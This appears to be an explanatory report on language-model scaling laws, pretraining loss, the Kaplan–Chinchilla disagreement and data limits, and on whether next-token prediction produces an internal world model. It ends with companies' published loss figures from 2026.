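# Diminishing returns in scaling language models, and whether next-token prediction produces a world model

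## Next-token prediction, scaling and what counts as a world model

A large language model is a computer program that, given the opening of a text, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Such models underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses the term for large transformers that also process images and tool commands, but the disputes about what these systems learn mostly concern training on text.

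Two of those disputes have continued in parallel for years. One is whether ever larger training runs still bring worthwhile improvements. The other is whether a system that learns by predicting text forms an internal model of the world the text describes, including physical objects such as cups, marbles and tables.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A common word such as "like" is usually one token, while a rare one such as "chocolatier" may be two or three.

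The transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each input. The vector at "like" in "I really like" therefore contains information from "I" and "really", and differs from the vector at "like" in "a man like him". A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that they are all positive and add up to 1. To generate text, the model picks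 a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs again.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed. General knowledge about cups therefore has to be stored in the weights, but a record of where a particular cup is in a story has to be in the activations, so researchers look for it there.

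### Loss, worked through on one sentence

Developers score a model by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, that the first is given, and that a model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the rest:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
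| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average of the last column, 3.38, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 29, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.05, which would lower the loss to 2.84. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. No model could reach an average of zero on ordinary text, because people finish the same sentence in different ways.

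With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity measures compression. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls the negative log of a token's probability its surprisal, which is the smallest number of bits that can encode the token for anyone who has the same model. The three predictions in the table take 14.6 bits in total, and 12.3 with the better model. A program that predicts text well can therefore store it in less space, and pretraining directly minimises that space.

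Loss figures from different sources are not always comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that tokenizers and datasets affect the score. In the example sentence, if a tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model is practically certain of "olate" once it has "choc", the total penalty stays the same but is averaged over four tokens instead of three. The loss drops from 3.38 to 2.53 with no improvement in prediction.

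### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Starting from random weights, the model repeatedly predicts each token in a stretch of text from the tokens before it. After each pass, the training algorithm computes the loss and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual text more probable. Backpropagation calculates these adjustments by working backwards from the loss through the layers. The result is a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because its training text includes documents such as exam papers, where one question often follows another.

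Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It typically includes both further training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Raschka says pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Pretraining loss is therefore a limited measure of a finished product, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase complains that it is "missing at least half the picture".

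### Why the two questions travel together

The case for larger training runs rests on scaling laws. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, sums up the finding that loss falls predictably, following a power law, as developers increase model size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). People who speak of diminishing returns may mean the shrinking gains expected under this power law, or gains smaller than it predicts.

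Neither version settles what a model has learned when its loss falls. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the intelligence of modern AI to training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and describes other techniques as mostly "harnessing" what that process produces. If training a better predictor also produces a world model, larger runs could reach an understanding of physical reality through text. Otherwise, loss could keep falling for years without bringing models any closer to that understanding. Arguments about budgets therefore often become arguments about what is inside the network.

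Lower loss and a better world model are different things and can be only loosely related. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on tracking where some object is, and a model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 0.1 to 0.9. This is a large gain in object tracking, but it lowers the average loss by only ln 9 divided by 1,000, or about 0.002 nats per token. A slightly better grasp of legal boilerplate could lower the loss by the same amount.

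### The older sense: predicting the results of actions

The idea of an inner model is older than machine learning. In the 1940s the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In AI, people who wanted to build machines that act adopted the idea. For them, a world model is a component that predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action.

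In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a controller network that chose actions and a "model network" that predicted the next input, including special signals for pain and pleasure, from the last input and the action. The paper does not use the phrase "world model". The controller learned through the model network, by calculating how a change in its actions would change the predicted pain. Schmidhuber also described a deadlock in which the controller keeps repeating one action, so the model network never learns what other actions would do. One remedy was to give the controller extra reward whenever the model network's predictions were wrong. This remedy isn't available to a language model in pretraining, because it learns from text its developers collected and takes no actions to test its predictions.

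The term became popular much later, with Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). Their best-known experiment uses a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. They recorded 10,000 runs of a car driving at random and trained one network to compress each image into 32 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed image from the current one, the action and a running memory of earlier steps. Neither network received any information about the score. A controller with only 867 parameters then learned to drive from what the two networks supplied. Using the compressed images alone, it wobbled and averaged 632 points. Adding the second network's memory raised the average to 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. In another game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside a simulation generated by their networks,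 then moved it to the real game.

A language model fits this tradition awkwardly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict how an environment responds to a given action from passive ones, which learn how observations tend to follow one another. Although pretraining on text looks passive, text often describes what people did and what happened next, so a model that continues "she let go of the glass" is in effect predicting the result of an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a system that has a language model write out what each possible click on a web page would lead to before choosing one. Accuracy falls substantially as the imagined sequences grow longer.

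### The newer sense: a state inside the network

Researchers who study the internals of language models usually use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the state of whatever the data describe. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls this an implicit world model, in contrast to an explicit one, which an agent can run forward to plan. The claim that next-token prediction produces an implicit world model has three versions of different strength, which a short story can help distinguish. Anna drops a marble into a cup, turns the cup upside down on the kitchen table, and carries the empty cup to the bedroom, leaving the marble in the kitchen.

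The weakest version of the claim is that the state can be decoded from the model's activations. Researchers record the activations as a language model processes the story, then fit a probe, a simple model that predicts the marble's location from them. If the probe succeeds on stories it was not fitted to, the activations contain that information in some form.

Successful decoding does not always show that a language model tracks the state of the world. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an experiment on very similar material, simple artificial stories about people and objects. A decoder recovered the state of affairs with 98.1% accuracy from activations in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. It did just as well, at 98.5%, using only the input vectors of each current sentence, before the language model had related the sentences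 to one another. The decoder was more elaborate than an ordinary probe and could add up the events itself, so its accuracy did not prove that the language model had done so.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the state. Researchers test this by changing the activations so that the probe reads "bedroom" and checking whether the model goes on to write that the marble is in the bedroom. If the output does not change, the information was present but the model did not use it for that answer.

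The strongest claim is that the representation is coherent and generalises. It should still work when the story is longer, the container is unfamiliar or the events come in an odd order, and the answers drawn from it should be consistent. For example, a model that places the marble in the kitchen should not also write that the marble rattles when Anna shakes the cup in the bedroom. A network can pass the intervention test on familiar stories and still fail these requirements.

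### A formal definition, and how it excludes trivial cases

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) is the most careful attempt to define the newer sense. Its running example is a network that other researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of the network's neurons turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative.

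| Symbol | Meaning | In the review network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *W* | the world | reviewers and their feelings |
| α | the process that turns the world into data | writing and collecting reviews |
| *f*₁ | the network's computation up to some point | the calculations that produce the activations |
| *M* | a simplified version of the world | the writer's sentiment |
| φ | a simple function from the world to *M* | a human labeller's judgement |
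| *g* | a simple function from activations to *M* | reading off the one neuron |

The activations contain a world model *M* if φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))), at least to a good approximation, for every state *w* of the world. Here φ(*w*) is the simplified version of the world obtained directly, by asking a person what the reviewer felt, and *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) is the version obtained through the text and the network.

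The definition needs the word "simple" because without it, anyone could take an arbitrary function of the activations as *g* and declare the result a model of something. Li and colleagues therefore require both φ and *g* to come from restricted classes fixed in advance. For *g* this often means linear functions, and for φ it can mean descriptions that a person would understand.

That still includes cases where the network has done nothing interesting, so further conditions exclude them. One is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so a linear map of the world inside a language model might not meet this condition. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) later made a comparison of this kind and found that fixed word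 vectors also predict facts about places and dates that the probe had not seen, though language models predict them better.

The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a long enough run of readings of a single quantity generally determines the full state of a system. For a swinging pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, five successive readings of the angle are normally enough. A network that receives those readings and turns out to "contain" the pendulum's state may only have passed on what was in its input.

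*Emergent* is the matching condition for the output, and it means that the training task did not require the network to output the feature. We would expect a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative to represent sentiment, because the task requires it. The character-predicting network was not trained to label sentiment, so its representation of sentiment was emergent.

Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* when some aspect of the output depends on it in the expected way. The review network meets this definition, because it wrote negative reviews when its makers held the neuron at one value and positive reviews when they held it at another. Its world model is only partial, since the neuron does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues speculate that people will find at most *local* world models in general-purpose systems, which would operate on only some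 kinds of input. They also allow that a network may combine a real internal state with brittle rules of thumb.

This definition deliberately does not require the network to predict the results of actions. It also deliberately does not treat good performance as proof of a world model, because a program could look up the next board position in tic-tac-toe from a table without error, and Li and colleagues would not say that it has a model of the game. The learned, emergent and causal conditions thus make the two weaker claims precise. A separate test is needed to determine whether a representation stays coherent in new situations.

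### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a language model passes the marble test up to the second strength. A probe finds the marble in the kitchen, and an intervention moves it to the bedroom and changes the model's answer to match. An interpretability researcher concludes that the model has a world model. A roboticist asks how far the marble will roll if a gripper nudges the table with a certain force, gets a useless answer, and concludes that it has none. Both read the evidence correctly, but by "world model" the researcher means a state that the network represents and uses, while the roboticist means a simulator that takes an action and returns its consequence. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite case, when a network is built as a simulator. Li and colleagues remark in a footnote that networks of the kind Ha and Schmidhuber built do not necessarily contain a world model under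 their definition, although Ha and Schmidhuber call them "world models".

Researchers fall into rough camps. Emily Bender and colleagues gave sceptics the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still treats the choice between parrots and emergent world models as central to the field. Many interpretability researchers lean towards emergent world models. Pachocki is among those who see large-scale prediction as the source of machine intelligence. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) cites two prominent scientists who think more is needed. Yann LeCun, who now runs a company devoted to world models, has called language models that predict token by token "doomed", and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, holds that general intelligence requires world models capable of understanding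 physical reality. *World Properties without World Models* is more agnostic, arguing that language models may have internal models of the world but that accurate decoding has not shown it.

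## What scaling laws say about returns to larger training runs

Scaling laws are relevant only to the dispute about budgets, because researchers can fit them without looking inside the network. Researchers can also use them to quantify "diminishing returns".

### How researchers fit the curves

A developer can usually afford only one attempt at its largest training run, so it wants to estimate the result in advance. Researchers therefore train many cheaper models first, varying the number of parameters (weights) and the amount of text, and record the loss each model reaches. They then fit a simple formula to these results and use it to predict the loss of the planned run.

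The formulas are power laws or sums of power laws. Under a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. For example, if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%.

Training a model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition for the prediction, and about four more operations for backpropagation. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens.

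### Two studies and their conflicting advice

In the first large study of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from as few as 768 parameters to as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since wide, shallow models came within a few percent of narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters. Model size and the amount of data mattered a great deal. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough text.

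Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to make models larger, rather than to train them on more text. In their analysis, the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.27, where *C* is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers built models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

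*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) then overturned the advice. The team trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which reached the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so that plotting loss against size gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. All three methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The recommended balance works out at about 20 tokens per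 parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted every part of a varied collection of test texts better than Gopher did, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

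### Why the studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it over a short warmup period and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early never reached the low rates that would have improved it.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) checked this by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing the setup one step at a time. The reproduction gave an exponent close to 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates).

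| Setup | Exponent of *C* for the best model size |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, at a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The suspected cause explains only a small part of the error, most of which came from how Kaplan and colleagues treated small models. Their compute figures left out the final layer, which accounts for a large share of the computation in a tiny network and very little in a huge one. Small models also had to train on more text than they needed just to finish the long warmup. Both problems made the best amount of text appear to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

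Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed Chinchilla's formula was true, then left out the vocabulary parameters and used only small model sizes, as the 2020 study had. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 2020 study's misleading 0.73. Van Duijn and colleagues still attribute the disagreement to runs that had not converged, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of the learning-rate schedule in these experiments.

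### The Chinchilla formula, with numbers

The formula from the third method is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it would remain even with unlimited text. *B*/*D*^β is the loss added by learning from a limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table starts from Chinchilla and splits each tenfold increase in compute evenly between parameters and tokens.

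| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07, the second by 0.05, and a third would lower it by less than 0.04. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by about 70% as much.

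The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its size penalty is only 0.052, but its data penalty is 0.251, bringing its total loss to 1.99. Chinchilla has a slightly larger size penalty and a much smaller data penalty.

### A mistake in the published constants

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that these constants were inaccurate (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The published formula fitted the recovered points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

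Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the problem, since it inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from the fitting program. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a program starts from a grid of initial guesses for the five constants (4,500 guesses in the Chinchilla study), improves each guess step by step and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had finished improving the guesses. A lead author confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explained why the confidence interval for one exponent was suspiciously narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Justifying that interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

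The corrected constants are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They make the third method consistent with 20 tokens per parameter and change the losses in the table to 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89. The practical advice did not change, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that it also holds under other changes to the analysis. The estimate of the floor, *E*, is less certain. The old constants predict a loss of 1.81 at a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, but under the corrected constants no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.82.

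### Two meanings of diminishing returns

Shrinking gains are part of scaling laws. In a November 2024 comment on Econlib, an economics site, the writer Gwern argued that the "severe diminishing returns" then in the news were well known, and that forecasters had been using the power laws all along. In the note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern uses "diminishing returns" only for results that are worse than the fitted law implies. People usually mean this when they say that scaling has "hit a wall".

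The expected returns to compute look much better when one counts only the loss that developers can reduce. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in the 2020 law, loss falls as the 20th root of compute, so halving it takes about a million times the compute. It adds that Chinchilla's curve is even worse because it bends away from a straight line. However, a loss floor above zero produces this kind of bend, and no developer can remove the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text. Pearce and Song count only the loss above the floor and obtain an exponent of 0.178 from the corrected constants. Halving that part takes about 50 times the compute, which is still expensive but well within what companies have managed in a few years.

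To find a wall in the second sense, a developer would have to fit a curve to small runs, train a much larger model in the same way, and get a loss clearly above the curve. This test depends on the accuracy of the formula used for the curve. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws, and on one large collection of runs its error in predicting larger models is about a third of Chinchilla's. On the furthest extrapolations in that collection, which matter most for an expensive run, its error is only slightly lower, at 2.32 against 2.46. A loss slightly above the curve for a much larger model could therefore be due to a fault in the formula.

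Recent company figures show no sign that pretraining progress is stalling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and the curve Kaplan published for Anthropic also falls. However, both curves plot loss against time rather than compute, so they do not test the scaling law directly.

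### What the last fraction of loss contains

Hoffmann and colleagues identify *E* with the entropy of natural text. Its value comes from extending a fitted formula to infinite model size and data, and nobody has measured it directly. It also depends on the tokenizer and the mix of text. A blog post, *LLM scaling laws and the 680 billion question*, gives 1.0 to 1.5 for English, well below both Chinchilla fits.

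A model whose loss is near the floor can still have much to learn. In the last row of the table, the loss is only 0.12 above the floor, but the previous section's example of a large gain in object tracking lowered the loss by about 0.002, so there would be room for more than 50 improvements of that size.

Small differences per token also add up over long passages. If a model's average loss on a 1,000-token text falls by 0.01 nats, the probability it gives that text rises by a factor of *e*^10, or about 22,000. Proofs and programs can be this long, and one wrong step can ruin them. A 0.01 drop doesn't necessarily bring a new ability, so benchmark gains have to be measured separately.

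### Why a power law?

One family of explanations starts from the data. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that natural datasets contain ever rarer features, whose frequencies follow a power law. To see how this could produce the curve, suppose text contains a long list of separate patterns, and the *k*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.34. A model with room for *N* patterns does best to learn the *N* most common. Its remaining error is the total frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned, which is proportional to 1/*N*^0.34, the same as Chinchilla's size penalty. On this account, larger models keep learning real patterns, but each additional pattern is useful less often.

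Another family of explanations starts from the network's structure. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a language model has to represent many more features than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which adds a term to the loss proportional to 1/width. Liu also argues that successive layers mostly average out one another's errors, which adds a term proportional to 1/depth. If a model's width and depth grow in proportion, its parameter count *N* grows as the cube of its width. Both terms should then shrink roughly as 1/*N*^0.33, with an exponent that is again very close to the fitted value.

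Two very different accounts both arrive at the observed exponent, which is a reason for caution about each. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the exponent unclear. The reason matters for budgets because a better network design won't change the exponent much if it comes from the statistics of text, but might if it comes from crowded vectors.

### Running out of text

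Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that, under the Chinchilla law, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens of training text and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is roughly 300 trillion tokens, and that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, training once on all of it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Another estimate, from around the start of 2025, put serious shortages of natural text at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with some chance of postponing them to 5 × 10²⁸.

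In practice developers use text faster than this, because 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for the cost of training. Larger models also cost more to run, so a company that serves millions of people prefers a smaller model trained on more text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has as many parameters as Chinchilla, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla. This preference also made models shrink for a while. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that the leading models of that time were about a tenth of the size of GPT-4.

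Developers can also reuse text. Chinchilla's formula doesn't cover this case, since it counts repeated text as new and has no term for memorisation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text. Beyond that, as the lecture notes *Scaling Laws* summarise their work, returns decline predictably until extra compute is better spent on parameters. In experiments with only 200 million tokens, large models memorised the text under standard training methods, but a well-tuned penalty on large weights restored a clean power law, even for models with 140 times Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens.

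Synthetic text, which models write to train other models, is harder to assess. A model that rephrases an encyclopaedia adds no facts, but it may make the existing ones easier to learn. Programs and proofs are more promising because a computer can check them and discard the failures, and what remains is better than the model's usual output. The leading companies use synthetic text widely but publish little about how much human text it can replace.

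If text ran out at 300 trillion tokens, limited data would add 0.036 to the loss under the published constants, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Increasing model size alone could still reduce the loss, but only toward a floor slightly higher than the one for unlimited data.

### Better data or better models

Developers also change their models and training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates from over 200 evaluations that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Even so, added compute contributed more to performance gains than better methods did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of this apparent algorithmic progress came from better data.

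The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested the idea in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text dataset, from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. For each improvement, they calculated how much more compute the 2019 version would have needed to reach the same score.

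At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better models had the same effect as using 3.7 times. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap, because together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, and not by the factor of 44 that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give.

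The experiment's main weakness is that its largest run used only about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute. Some improvements show their full benefit only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Small models may also benefit unusually from filtered text because they have no spare capacity for low-quality text. The choice of benchmark also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions resemble ordinary web prose. Patel and Han think better models contributed mainly by keeping training stable, which made huge runs possible.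 They also point out that most of the newer datasets are selections from the same web archive, which developers can't keep refining forever.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether scale is still the right investment. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better when discussing laws that single out models by their training compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats examples from that essay: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker sees a systematic trend in such pairs. Dubach also stresses that scaling laws reliably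 predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model will perform in use.

The examples are weaker evidence against scaling than they look, because scale includes training data as well as parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3's training. Chinchilla's formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for Llama 3 8B and 2.00 for GPT-3, so it already implies that the model with 8 billion parameters should beat the one with 175 billion. BLOOM was similar to GPT-3 in size and was trained on a similarly small amount of text.

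Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds. It was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about five times the compute of Llama 3 8B, and the same formula predicts a lower loss for it, 1.88. Llama 3 8B still outperformed it, which must be due to better data, a better training recipe or better post-training. Ranking the two models by compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

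The developers of Llama 3 could still have gained from a larger run. A recipe that is three times as efficient gives the result that the old recipe would have reached with three times the compute, and the next tenfold increase still helps. Forethought makes the same point as a criticism of the industry, arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step of progress but don't change how steeply that requirement rises from one step to the next. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) concludes that continued progress depends on repeated gains in efficiency. Forethought cites estimates that compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 each year, slightly more than the tenfold increase between rows of the Chinchilla table.

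Removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting training text can change both the constants and the exponents of a scaling law, so better data may steepen the curve as well as shift it. With a larger exponent, each tenfold increase in compute would remove a larger share of the loss above the floor, though the absolute gains would still shrink with each increase.

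## Pretraining loss at the leading AI companies, 2022 to 2026

For most of this period, the leading companies treated the pretraining losses of their newest models as trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs only in late 2026. Until then, outsiders arguing about whether further pretraining was still worthwhile relied on press reports, opinion surveys and people's impressions of the models.

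### What people believed in late 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that new models were falling short of their developers' hopes. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarised the reports as saying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might all be facing diminishing returns as they scaled up their next flagship models. Reuters cited a shortage of human-written text, rising costs with disappointing results, and energy shortages that delayed training. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, told Tech Brew that performance was saturating in pretraining but that post-training still had a lot of room for improvement.

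These reports relied on what insiders thought of the models, and the companies didn't publish the losses needed to check those opinions. Readers couldn't tell whether gains were shrinking as the scaling laws predict or were smaller than predicted.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. His forecast that text would run out is compatible with every model so far having landed on the fitted curve.

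OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the site that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT generations had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. By contrast, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

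Many researchers were sceptical too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 that asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample of the field, and about two thirds worked in academia.

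The question was about achieving general intelligence, not whether scaling had stopped working, though people often cite the result as evidence that it had. A researcher could expect loss to keep falling as the scaling laws predict and still answer "very unlikely", because they think general intelligence requires something that better prediction does not supply. The question also didn't specify whether "current approaches" included the reinforcement learning that was then producing the first reasoning models.

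### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits for training and stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

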